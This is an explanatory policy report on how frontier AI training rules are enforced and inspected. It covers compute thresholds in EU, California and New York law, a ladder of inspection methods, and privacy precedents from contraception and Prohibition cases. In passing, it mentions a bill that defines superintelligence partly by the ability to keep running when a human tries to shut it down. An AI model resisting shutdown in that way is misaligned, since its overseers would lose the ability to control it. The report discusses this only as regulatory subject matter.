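# Enforceability and Inspection of Frontier AI Training Rules

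## What training rules demand and what inspection can involve

Several governments now regulate the training of the most capable AI models. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. Most of the rules in force require a company whose training uses more than a set amount of computation to notify an authority, publish safety documents, or both. Some legislators and researchers want to go further and forbid training above a certain size or by a certain method. To check whether a company has followed any of these rules without relying on its word, an authority has to inspect some of its data centres, code or records. Anyone deciding whether to adopt such a rule must therefore also decide how much inspection to allow.

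Suppose a law requires companies to report every training run above 10^26 operations. One company announces a strong new model and tells the regulator that its training took 8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth below the threshold, so it has nothing to report. The regulator has doubts because the company rented an unusually large number of chips that year. It could ask for the calculation behind the figure, or ask the chips' owner how many it rented out and for how long. It could also question engineers, read the training logs, or send inspectors into the data centre. More intrusive inspection can make the regulator surer of the figure, but it also reveals more unrelated information.

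A training run is the continuous computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. During the run, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The computation a run uses is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A cluster of chips that sustains 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) needs about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 290 days to reach 10^26. The developer is the company that trains the model (EU law calls it the provider), and the compute provider is the company, usually a cloud company, that owns the chips and rents them out. Some developers, including Google, own their chips, so there is no separate compute provider to ask about the run.

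Lawmakers use compute as a trigger because it is one of the few things about a model that anyone can know early. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons for the choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. Compute rises with capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as compute providers may be able to check it without seeing proprietary information. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. They concede that the link with capability has weakened, since newer models get part of their ability from extra computation when they are used and from data that other models generated.

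The unit is clear enough, but developers and regulators could disagree about which compute to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the compute used to develop a model, including compute for abandoned versions and for any "teacher" model whose outputs were used in training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out the abandoned versions. Whether the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 told the truth and complied with the law may therefore depend on which convention applies.

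### Five kinds of rule

Training rules fall into five kinds, which differ in the fact an inspector would have to establish.

A rule may require a developer to report a training run. The EU's notification duty does this now, and US Executive Order 14110 did it for a time. The inspector has to check a number for a run the developer has disclosed and consider whether there are others it has not.

A prior-notice rule requires developers to report a training run before it starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes a version in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would verify the notice before granting access to large numbers of chips. In practice, a reporting rule can have much the same effect as a prior-notice rule. Erben and colleagues propose that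 the EU duty should arise when a developer commits resources to the main phase of training, so developers would often have to notify before the run began.

Other rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require a developer to test its model and document its safety. Inspecting compliance with these rules is a much wider inquiry than checking a number, because the inspector has to judge whether the tests took place, whether they were any good, and whether the published documents describe them honestly.

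A size cap, which remains a proposal, would forbid training runs above a given amount of compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an international treaty for a global compute cap in 2023, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists their paper among its references. Enforcing a cap would require showing that nobody subject to it ran anything larger.

The last kind forbids a method of training. The current example is "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban it, and Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To enforce a ban on the practice, inspectors have to read code and talk to engineers to find out how the developer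 built the model, whereas a ban on models with the capability requires testing the model itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, also targets capability. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research and the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

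### The duties now in law

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. Under Article 55, the developer also has continuing duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

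Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus is an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

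California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its training compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times Europe's, and the count includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the law mainly covers developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The deadline is 24 hours if someone's death is imminent.

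New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

The threshold is again 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification by the developer, and the Act applies as soon as a company starts a run for which it intends to use that much compute. Every such company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours,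 and to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have additional duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the state, and submit a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The state's Attorney General may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

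New York has also begun to build the staff to enforce this. A new office within the Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A week later, the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit. Large developers will pay pro rata shares of the new office's costs, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

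In both states, the compute figure mainly determines who has these duties, and the developer is the first to apply that test to itself. National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions. A regulator who doubted a developer's figure would probably ask for that memorandum first.

The United States had a federal reporting rule until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned runs, along with their protections for the model weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

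The federal measures that have followed are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September, six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits, which the president called "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

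A binding federal law is possible but not close. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers that train models above 10^26 operations to undergo independent audits and report incidents. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding substantive duties in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. If that version passes, California and New York could keep any duties that protect the public more than the federal ones do.

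### The ladder of inspection

An inspection is any check in which an outsider examines records, systems, premises or people instead of relying on the developer's statement. The levels below start with that statement and end with permanent observation.

| Rung | What the outsider has | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer's own figure or declaration | What the developer claims |
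| Supporting documents | Itemised compute accounts, test reports, internal policies | How the developer arrived at the claim, and whether its papers agree with one another |
| Data from third parties | A compute provider's rental and usage records, electricity bills, chip sales | How much hardware the developer had and for how long, but hardly what it ran |
| Access to the model | Permission to put questions and tasks to the model | What the model can do, but little about how it came to do it |
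| Access to code, data and staff | Training code, logs, datasets, interviews with engineers | What the run did and by what method, plus much about the developer's other work |
| Entry to premises | A visit to the offices or the data centre | Whether the machines match the records |
| Continuous monitoring | Meters, monitoring devices on chips, or resident inspectors | What the hardware does over time, including at moments the developer did not choose |

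Some of these forms of inspection would help much more than others to resolve the disputed figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues call for an auditable report in which the developer justifies every estimate and exemption. Such a report would quickly show whether the dispute is only about what to count. If the dispute is about honesty, the compute provider's records are the natural next step, because a developer that rented far more chip time than its figure implies would need to explain the difference. Testing the model would add little, since a strong model may come from better methods rather than more compute. The training logs could settle the matter, but they would also show the inspector how the developer trains its models.

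The laws now in force rely mostly on less intrusive methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and the EU goes somewhat beyond self-reporting. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. The American order of June 2026 also seeks access to the model, but only with the developer's consent.

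An inspection's place on the ladder is only a rough guide to how intrusive it is, meaning how much it reveals beyond whether the developer kept the rule, and about how many people or firms. The UN board discusses a tamper-detecting meter that records the energy use of chips and reports it remotely. The meter would be at the top of the ladder because it would run all the time, yet it could not reveal what the chips were computing. An inspector would learn far more from an afternoon with the training code. Whistleblowers do not fit the ladder neatly either, since an employee who comes forward gives the authority inside knowledge without an inspector entering the building.

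### What inspection can expose

Inspection can put five interests at risk. The developer has trade secrets to protect, since its code, its choice of data and sometimes the compute figure itself could help a rival. The model's weights also need to be kept secure, because anyone who steals a copy has the whole model, and each outsider with access is another route to theft. Customers have a privacy interest, since developers may hold their conversations with the model and a compute provider's records may cover other tenants not involved in the dispute. Employees have one too, if an inspector reads their messages or questions them about their colleagues. The fifth interest is national security, because foreign governments would also like to know what an inspector finds. The UN board notes that even the location or capacity of a country's computing hardware could reveal strategically sensitive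 information.

New York's law protects some of these interests by letting a developer redact parts of its public transparency report if publishing them would reveal trade secrets, weaken cybersecurity, endanger public safety or national security, or break another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a developer must justify its redactions and keep records of them. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. A regulator who doubts the report may well want to read the redacted passages.

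## When a need for intrusive inspection counts against a rule

Any rule that depends on inspection will expose some secrets. Some judges and philosophers have argued that if officials can enforce a rule only by prying, that is a reason not to have the rule. They mostly had private life in mind, and the best-known statement of the argument concerns contraception. The argument contains several claims, some much stronger than others, and only some apply to data centres.

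### The Connecticut contraception cases

Connecticut once made it a crime for anyone, including married couples, to use a contraceptive. Offenders faced a fine of at least $50, up to a year in prison, or both. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), most U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to dismiss a challenge to the law because they saw no real threat of prosecution. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented and argued that the law was unconstitutional.

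Harlan objected to the means Connecticut had chosen to act on its view that contraception was immoral. He did not dispute the view itself, and he thought courts should hesitate long before overruling a legislature on such a controversial question. But the state could have acted on the same view by making contraception a ground for divorce or by giving tax benefits to large families. Instead it had used the criminal law, which brought with it the power to arrest and search.

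Harlan argued that even if the police never entered a house, a prosecutor would have to prove how a married couple conducted their sexual relations. No safeguard could prevent this exposure, because it came from what the law required the state to prove, and the accused would at least need the chance to deny the charge. A ban on a training method has a similar problem, since someone may eventually have to describe the method to a judge.

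Harlan also limited his argument. He called it absurd to suggest that the home could be "a sanctuary for crime", and he accepted that the state could investigate adultery, homosexuality and incest however privately people practised them. Few people would now defend that whole list. He objected that Connecticut accepted and encouraged marriage, yet used the criminal law to regulate its most intimate details. He found it conclusive that no other state, and no foreign country he could discover, had made the use of contraceptives a crime. Novelty is weaker evidence against a rule on AI training, because AI training is itself new.

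The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down four years later in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965). Police had arrested the director and the medical director of a New Haven birth-control clinic, and a court had fined each of them $100 for helping married people break the law. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that the state had done the greatest possible damage to the marriage relationship by forbidding the use of contraceptives when it could have regulated their manufacture or sale. He asked whether anyone would let the police search "the sacred precincts of marital bedrooms" for signs of contraceptives, and called the idea repulsive.

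The case before Douglas had not required such a search, since the defendants worked in a clinic. He was describing what full enforcement would take. His contrast between use and sale matters because the state could have pursued much of its policy by prosecuting only clinics and sellers, without searching bedrooms. An intrusive rule often has a less intrusive alternative that applies at a different stage, such as sale rather than use.

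### Bentham, Packer and Stuntz

The idea that enforcement can do more harm than good is older than these cases. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, built it into his theory of punishment in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He argued that all punishment is an evil, so a state should use it only to prevent a greater one. His chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* lists four cases that fail this test. Punishment is groundless if the act does no harm on the whole, inefficacious if it cannot prevent the harm, unprofitable if it causes more harm than it prevents, and needless if a less harmful measure would work.

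Bentham's account of the evils of punishment can also cover inspection. If nobody can check whether people obey a rule, its penalties will deter few of them and are inefficacious. If checking does more damage than the offence, enforcement is unprofitable. His section on unprofitable punishment also counts the burden on people who obey the law, and inspection falls on them as well as on offenders. Later in the book he made the connection himself, using drunkenness and fornication as examples. He thought the great difficulty in suppressing them would be getting evidence, and that the state could not seriously try without spreading alarm through every family.

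In *The Limits of the Criminal Sanction* (1968), the American law professor Herbert Packer set out what a rational lawmaker should want to know before making something a crime. Several of his criteria concern enforcement, including whether the police could enforce the law even-handedly, whether trying to would severely strain the criminal process, and whether there is a reasonable alternative to criminal punishment. Training rules mostly rely on civil penalties, so some of these criteria apply to them less strongly, but the question about alternatives applies to any sanction.

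*Criminalization and Decriminalization*, a survey of such criteria, reports considerable agreement that many laws reformers want to repeal are invasive, hypocritical, unenforceable or too costly to enforce. These faults are separate, since a law can be invasive but enforceable. A reader who dislikes a training rule should identify which fault it has.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth protects people from having to testify against themselves. *The substantive origins of criminal procedure* (Stuntz, 1995) traces both to investigations of heresy and seditious libel before police forces existed, though lawyers now associate them with everyday police work. Limits on gathering evidence made it harder to punish people for their religion or politics. When the Supreme Court began to develop the two amendments in the late nineteenth century, the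 key cases concerned railroad and antitrust regulation.

On Stuntz's account, search rules indirectly restrained what governments could forbid. He compared their history to that of free speech and of *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The comparison shows that this restraint had drawbacks as well as benefits, because it slowed the regulation of monopolies as well as the prosecution of heretics. The difficulty of enforcing a rule without intrusive searches therefore does not settle whether the rule is good.

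### How Prohibition spared the home

A legislature can also keep a rule but give up part of its enforcement. The *Volstead Act* (1920), the federal statute that put Prohibition into effect, limited enforcement in private homes, though it did not exempt them entirely.

Section 25 made it unlawful to possess liquor, or equipment for making it, intended for use in violating the Act. It also barred search warrants for a private dwelling unless someone was using it to sell liquor unlawfully or using part of it for a business such as a shop or restaurant. Under the text quoted in *United States ex rel. Soeder v. Crossen*, a "private dwelling" included rooms in an apartment house, hotel or boarding house if people lived in them rather than staying temporarily.

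Section 33, quoted in *The Volstead Act and Prohibition* (2008), allowed people to keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and their genuine guests if they could prove they had acquired it lawfully. Congress had therefore narrowed the rule itself for people who drank what they already owned.

By contrast, the Act forbade home distilling, but the police could not get a warrant to search a home for a still without evidence of sales or business use. In *United States v. Richards* (1927), the government tried to avoid this limit by arguing that a separate tax law, which made it a crime to run a distillery without posting a bond, allowed warrants for dwellings without evidence of sale. Whatever the merits of that argument, Congress had plainly accepted that some home distillers would escape detection. It focused enforcement on sellers, who supplied more people and were easier to find.

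### Four claims about intrusive rules

A rule can be justified even if officials can enforce it only by intrusive inspection, as the law against child abuse shows. A parent who beats a small child usually does so indoors, and the child may be too young or too frightened to tell anyone. To prove the abuse, a social worker may have to enter the house, a doctor may have to examine the child, and a court may have to hear details of the family's life. Hardly anyone concludes that the law should permit the beating. Harlan's remark about sanctuaries for crime also contradicts the strongest form of the objection, that such rules are always wrong, so people who hold that view cannot rely on him.

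It is more plausible that the harm a rule prevents must outweigh the intrusion. Simmons, in *Ending the Zero-Sum Game* (2013), discusses a formula that the legal scholar Craig Lerner proposed for individual searches. A search is reasonable if

C < P × B

where C is the social cost of the intrusion, P is the probability that the search succeeds, and B is the social benefit if it does. Lerner adapted the formula from a test for negligence in accident law. B grows with the seriousness of the offence, so the police may do more to catch a murderer than a shoplifter. Courts have shown little interest in letting seriousness count in this way, as Simmons notes, but a legislature is free to do so.

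The formula handles the abuse case well. B is very large, and if a teacher has reported bruises, P is high enough to justify a visit. A plan to search every home in the country for signs of abuse would fail, even though the harm is equally grave, because P would be tiny for most homes and the total intrusion enormous. A serious harm can justify a rule and some inspections to enforce it without justifying every inspection that would help.

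Adding up the searches conducted under a rule is not enough to judge the whole rule. An inspection that finds nothing may still have deterred a breach, so the formula can understate the benefit. It can also overstate the benefit by counting results that could have been achieved without a search. Strossen (1988), in *The Fourth Amendment in the Balance*, criticised the Supreme Court for not systematically examining a search's marginal benefit, meaning what it adds to what the police could have achieved without it.

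The larger difficulty is that the result depends on estimates. If an inspection does 50 units of harm through exposure and might prevent a breach that would do a million, then a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the breach gives an expected benefit of 100 units, and the inspection is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected benefit is only 10 units, and the inspection is not worthwhile. Experts can easily disagree by more than a factor of ten about catastrophic risks from AI training, so they can get opposite answers from the same formula. Adding up harms and benefits also hides who bears them, since a small gain for millions of people can outweigh a severe intrusion on a few.

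Many lawyers would instead say that a rule is acceptable only if officials enforce it by the least intrusive means. As Strossen defines this requirement, a government may not intrude on individual rights to pursue a goal if it can advance the goal less intrusively. She argued that courts should apply the requirement consistently to searches, and criticised Supreme Court decisions that had explicitly refused to. Douglas's contrast between banning the use of contraceptives and regulating their sale reflects much the same idea. In an abuse case, officials would have to speak to the teacher and the family doctor before entering the home.

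This requirement is good at removing unnecessary intrusion, but it doesn't test the goal itself. If Connecticut wanted to stop every married couple from using contraceptives, proving what happened in the bedroom may have been the least intrusive way to catch them, and the law would then have passed the test. The requirement also compares only measures that work equally well, so it can't be used to justify giving up a little enforcement for a lot of privacy, as Congress did with home distilling. Finding every still, even by the least intrusive means, would probably have required police to search people's kitchens.

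A final argument is that the need for intrusion shows that the conduct was private and therefore none of the state's business. This is partly right. Victims usually complain, so the police learn of the offence without having to look for it. If officials can discover an offence only by searching for it, as with a couple's use of contraceptives, that is some evidence that it has no victim.

However, the need for intrusive inspection is unreliable evidence that an activity affects nobody else. Inspection may be needed because the victims cannot complain, as with small children, or because they do not know about the harm, as with people who live downstream from a factory that empties its tanks into the river at night. In other cases the harm has not happened yet, which is the usual worry about AI training. A dangerous model could hurt people who had never heard of the training run, perhaps months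 after it ended. An objector who thinks a training run is the developer's own affair has to show that it endangers nobody else, even if inspection would be easy.

The objection is defensible when critics count only the intrusion that no equally effective check could avoid, weigh it against the harm the rule would prevent, and then consider whether a less intrusive but less effective check would be better overall.

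### Passing a rule and not enforcing it

Enforcing an intrusive rule lightly may not avoid the problem. *The Right to Privacy and the Rule of Law*, a 2013 blog post, argues that a law is worse, not milder, when officials can enforce it only arbitrarily. It rejects as bizarre the argument, made by some critics of *Griswold*, that the Court had no need to intervene because Connecticut could not have enforced its ban in most circumstances. Its example is Virginia's sodomy law, which Ken Cuccinelli wanted to use against a man in his late forties who had had consensual oral sex with girls of 16 and 17. The post argues that either no other Virginia law forbade what the man did or prosecutors should have used the law that did, and that the sodomy law let them punish someone they disapproved of for other reasons.

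Events in Connecticut support the objection. The Court dismissed the first challenge in June 1961 because prosecution seemed unlikely, and the police arrested the clinic's directors that November. Harlan had warned in dissent that the state was keeping the law as a threat it could carry out at any time. He also inferred from the lack of prosecutions that Connecticut either did not think the policy very important or did not think its chosen means appropriate or necessary.

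Thomas (2024) treats enforcing the law as one of the state's basic functions, within limits on how it may treat the people it governs. If that is right, legislators should not pass a rule they would be ashamed to see enforced.

Most of this criticism does not apply to the Volstead Act. Congress wrote the protection for homes into the statute, and it covered every private dwelling that met the definition, so no official decided which households to spare. A regulator of AI training could likewise promise never to demand a developer's source code. The promise would need to be in the law for every developer to rely on it, because a regulator could abandon an informal practice when dealing with a developer that had annoyed the government. Light enforcement would also favour dishonest developers, since honest ones would comply anyway and bear the cost.

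### Can a majority agree to be searched?

In a democracy, the people subject to intrusive inspection may have voted for it. Worf, in *The Case for Rational Basis Review of General Suspicionless Searches and Seizures* (2007), argues that courts should generally defer to a legislature that authorises searches of whole groups, such as passengers at an airport. If a majority gives up some of its own privacy for better enforcement, and everyone bears the burden, the people affected can protect themselves at the next election. Worf quotes Stuntz, who compares searching a few individuals to taking their property and searching everybody to taxing them.

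Worf makes exceptions for searches that single out minorities with little political power and for laws that give officials wide discretion over whom to search. But a rule that is written to treat everyone the same can still burden some people more than others. Simmons recounts Lerner's example of a Black driver stopped by the police for the tenth time in a year, who may feel the intrusion far more than a white driver stopped once. A harder problem is that Connecticut's ban applied to every couple in the state, and even if a majority had supported it, a couple who had voted against it would not have found a search of their bedroom acceptable.

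Training rules fit this theory awkwardly. The burden of inspections would be uneven because it would fall on a handful of companies. But these companies have political influence, with executives who sign accords at the White House, and they can be expected to argue their own case. The people who use their models are in a weaker position. Worf thinks voters have an advantage in resisting general searches because they can see the burden, as they do in an airport queue. A user would probably never find out that an inspector had read their conversation in a log.

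### Searches that reveal only a breach

Milstein, in *Fortress of Solitude or Lair of Malevolence* (2003), compares two ways of searching for heroin. In the first, a police officer follows a man for days, notes where he goes and whom he meets, obtains a warrant and ransacks his home. The officer finds no drugs, but the search frightens the family and causes gossip among the neighbours. In the second, an officer points a device at the house. It gives an alert if it detects heroin and reveals nothing else. Milstein prefers the device, and thinks courts should judge a search by its intrusiveness and collateral damage, regardless of where it takes place.

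A search of this kind is binary, meaning it can reveal only whether there is a breach. Simmons gives the drug-sniffing dog as a real example. The Supreme Court has held that a dog's sniff infringes no constitutionally protected right if it can reveal only the presence of contraband. A house search that finds drugs is different because the police also see much other private information.

A binary search weakens the objection to intrusive rules because it makes C very small for anyone who has complied. Far more inspections then pass the weighing test, and officials have to explain why they would rather use a more intrusive method, such as ransacking a house. For the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a binary check would show only whether its training had exceeded 10^26. Cryptographic checks are designed to do something close to this. A binary check is poorly suited to a duty to test a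 model properly, because an inspector has to judge how good the tests were.

Accuracy matters too. Suppose the police scan 10,000 homes, ten of which contain heroin, with a device that never misses the drug but gives a false alert in 1% of the other homes. About 100 of the roughly 110 alerts will come from innocent households, which may then face a full search. Checking only a few AI developers would produce fewer false alerts, but each could open a company's most valuable secrets to inspection.

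Even a perfect binary search cannot make a bad rule good. A scanner that could detect contraceptives through a bedroom wall, and nothing else, would spare most couples a physical search, but it would also let Connecticut enforce its ban against all the others. If search rules limit the enforcement of bad laws, as Stuntz's history suggests, this scanner would remove that limit. Penney (2007), in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Novel Search Technologies*, includes this concern in an economic theory of privacy. He sees no reason to protect privacy when its main effect is to impede the optimal deterrence of crime, but he counts it as a benefit of privacy rules that they can limit the enforcement of inefficient prohibitions. A proposal for less intrusive checks therefore answers only people who object to the inspection, since those who object to the rule will like the proposal less the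 better the checks work.

### What carries over to companies

Harlan and Douglas based their argument on marriage and family life, which companies do not have. Douglas expressly set the case apart from laws on "economic problems, business affairs, or social conditions", whose wisdom he thought the Court should not judge. American courts also give business premises less protection from searches than they give homes. If a company's wish for secrecy were enough to defeat a rule, it would also defeat tax audits and factory inspections.

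Companies have valuable secrets, but inspection harms them differently than it harms the couple in the bedroom. Being watched injures the couple even if the watcher never tells anyone. A developer loses little when an inspector learns its training method, but a great deal if a competitor then learns it from the inspector. Confidentiality duties and limits on copying can therefore protect a company better than they could protect the couple. They offer less protection for model weights, because a single theft is enough to do the damage. Harlan's point about proof in court also applies to companies, since a secret that survives the inspection may still come out at trial.

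The privacy argument regains most of its force when a company holds information about other people. Douglas relied partly on *NAACP v. Alabama*, in which the Court had protected a civil rights organisation's membership list because disclosure would probably restrain its members' freedom of association. The organisation was defending its members' privacy, and a developer could similarly defend the privacy of its employees' messages and its users' conversations, some of which will be about an illness or a failing marriage. An inspector who wants to know how much compute a run used has no obvious need to read either, so a rule that gives access to them needs a separate justification.

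### Questions to put to a rule

1. What harm would the rule prevent, and could the people at risk discover the danger and complain without an inspection?
2. What exactly must an inspector establish to prove a breach, and what else will the inspector see on the way?
3. How many more breaches would the intrusive check find or deter than the next less intrusive one?
4. Could a different rule, such as one on the sale or rental of chips, achieve most of the same benefit with less exposure?
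5. Whose information would the inspection expose, and would those people know about it?
6. Does the law itself say whom officials may inspect and what they may not demand, or do the officials decide?
7. Would the rule be worth having if inspection revealed nothing except breaches? If not, the objection is to the rule, and better inspection will not answer it.

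## How to estimate how much inspection a rule needs

An intrusive check is worth having only if it finds or deters enough breaches that a milder check would miss, so someone has to estimate the number of those breaches. Regulators in other fields have the same problem, and some governments require officials to work on it before a rule exists.

### Dutch and OECD tests

Under the Dutch government's *Drafting Instructions for Legislation* (2017), ministers and their officials may not decide to draft a regulation until they have established that the state can adequately enforce it. They must discuss enforcement with the bodies that will carry it out, and commit the necessary resources when they decide to go ahead. According to the notes to the instructions, a rule should leave little room for disputes over interpretation and have few exceptions. Where possible, it should concern situations that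 are visible or objectively verifiable. Both the people who must obey the rule and those who must enforce it should think it workable.

A compute threshold does fairly well on visibility, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. A ban on a training method does badly, because two runs on identical machines can differ only in their code. The EU's threshold falls short on the other principles, because developers can dispute which compute counts and the law lets them argue that their model is an exception.

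The Dutch Council of State, an independent adviser, reviews draft laws before they reach parliament, though its opinions do not bind the government. To assess practicability and enforceability under its 2022 framework, the Council asks whether the drafters consulted the supervising authorities, whether those authorities found the rule clear enough to enforce, and whether they will have enough staff and money in the short term. It also asks for the evidence.

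Dutch practice has been less thorough than these requirements suggest. A chapter in Comtois and de Graaf's *On Lawmaking and Public Trust* (2016) reports on 306 published studies of proposed Dutch policies and rules from 2005 to 2011. Only 11% dealt with the consequences for implementation or its feasibility, and 15% of the 306 came after the government had made its decision.

The OECD's 2014 principles on inspections call for regulators to base inspections on evidence and to make their frequency proportionate to the risk. An earlier OECD report, Parker's *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure* (2000), explains that good evidence is hard to get because inspectors usually visit the firms they suspect, so their results do not show how many firms break the rule overall. Florida's environmental regulator dealt with this by choosing some sites at random and by inspecting every site in groups that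 were small. The second method would suit AI training, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

Parker also warns against relying on the compliance rate alone. In her example, 95% of Florida's sites obey the rules, but the other 5% could cause half the pollution. Likewise, if 19 of 20 training runs were properly reported, the remaining one could still be the most dangerous.

### The Table of Eleven

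The Dutch Ministry of Justice developed a more detailed test, the Table of Eleven, in 1993 with the researcher Dick Ruimschotel and Erasmus University Rotterdam. It lists the factors that determine whether people obey a rule. Five concern spontaneous compliance (compliance that would occur without any enforcement), four concern control, and two concern sanctions. Officials score each factor from one (weak) to five (strong). They can do this in a meeting of experts or by surveying the people the rule applies to, which is more reliable but costs more.

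Parker and Nielsen's *Compliance* reports that the table's designers recommend assessing one group and one specific duty at a time. The example below covers large AI developers and the EU duty to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The ratings are rough judgements, and a proper assessment would involve the developers and the Commission's staff.

| Group | Factor | Rating for the EU reporting duty |
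|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Knowledge of the rule | Fairly strong. Developers know the threshold, but can disagree about what to count. |
| Spontaneous | Costs and benefits of obeying | Weak. The notice is cheap, but it brings costly duties to test the model and reduce its risks. |
| Spontaneous | Acceptance of the rule | Mixed. Some developers have agreed to outside audits, but that is not the same as accepting this duty. |
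| Spontaneous | General habit of obeying the law | Probably fairly strong in large companies with legal departments. |
| Spontaneous | Informal control by customers, investors and others | Weak. They could punish a developer, but they cannot see its compute records. |
| Control | Chance that someone reports a breach | Fairly strong for a very large run, since many employees would know about it. |
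| Control | Chance of an inspection | Weak so far. The Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026. |
| Control | Chance that an inspection finds the breach | Weak. The developer supplies the documents, which may not mention an undeclared run. |
| Control | Selectivity, or skill in choosing whom to inspect | Fairly strong. Few companies have enough chips. |
| Sanctions | Chance of a sanction after detection | Uncertain. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. |
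| Sanctions | Severity of the sanction | Strong for most breaches, but perhaps not for the most profitable ones. |

Most of the weak factors could be improved without more intrusive inspection. For example, the Commission could examine every large developer's compute accounts each year, which would make an inspection almost certain and would still be one of the less intrusive forms. The only direct reason to seek deeper access is a low chance that an inspection would find the breach, and even then the compute provider's rental records may help more than the developer's code.

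Parker describes a similar order of work, in which officials first look for ways to increase spontaneous compliance, then add controls and sanctions where that is not enough. For the reporting duty, they would start by settling which compute counts, because a developer that misunderstands the rule will break it however often inspectors visit.

Parker and Nielsen expanded the table to 14 questions. Among other changes, they added whether the group respects the regulator and whether it has the money and expertise to comply. They note that a firm can also use money and expertise to evade a rule or fight the regulator, which is a real risk with large AI developers. They also stress what the firm believes about enforcement. An inspection programme that developers think is superficial will deter few of them, even if it is thorough.

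### When a fine is enough

The table shows where a rule is weak, but not how much inspection would make up for it. A simple condition from the economics of deterrence gives a first estimate. A developer that cares only about money will obey if

p × F ≥ g

where p is the chance that it has to pay the fine, F is the size of the fine, and g is what it gains from the breach. The left side is the fine it should expect on average. The gain could be the cost of the safety tests it avoids, or the profit from releasing a model some months earlier.

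The value of p depends on a chain of events in the Table of Eleven. If the authority inspects half of the developers, finds half of the breaches among those it inspects, and fines 40% of the offenders it finds, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. Better inspection raises only the share of breaches found among inspected developers. If the authority rarely fines the offenders it finds, giving its inspectors access to source code will make little difference to deterrence.

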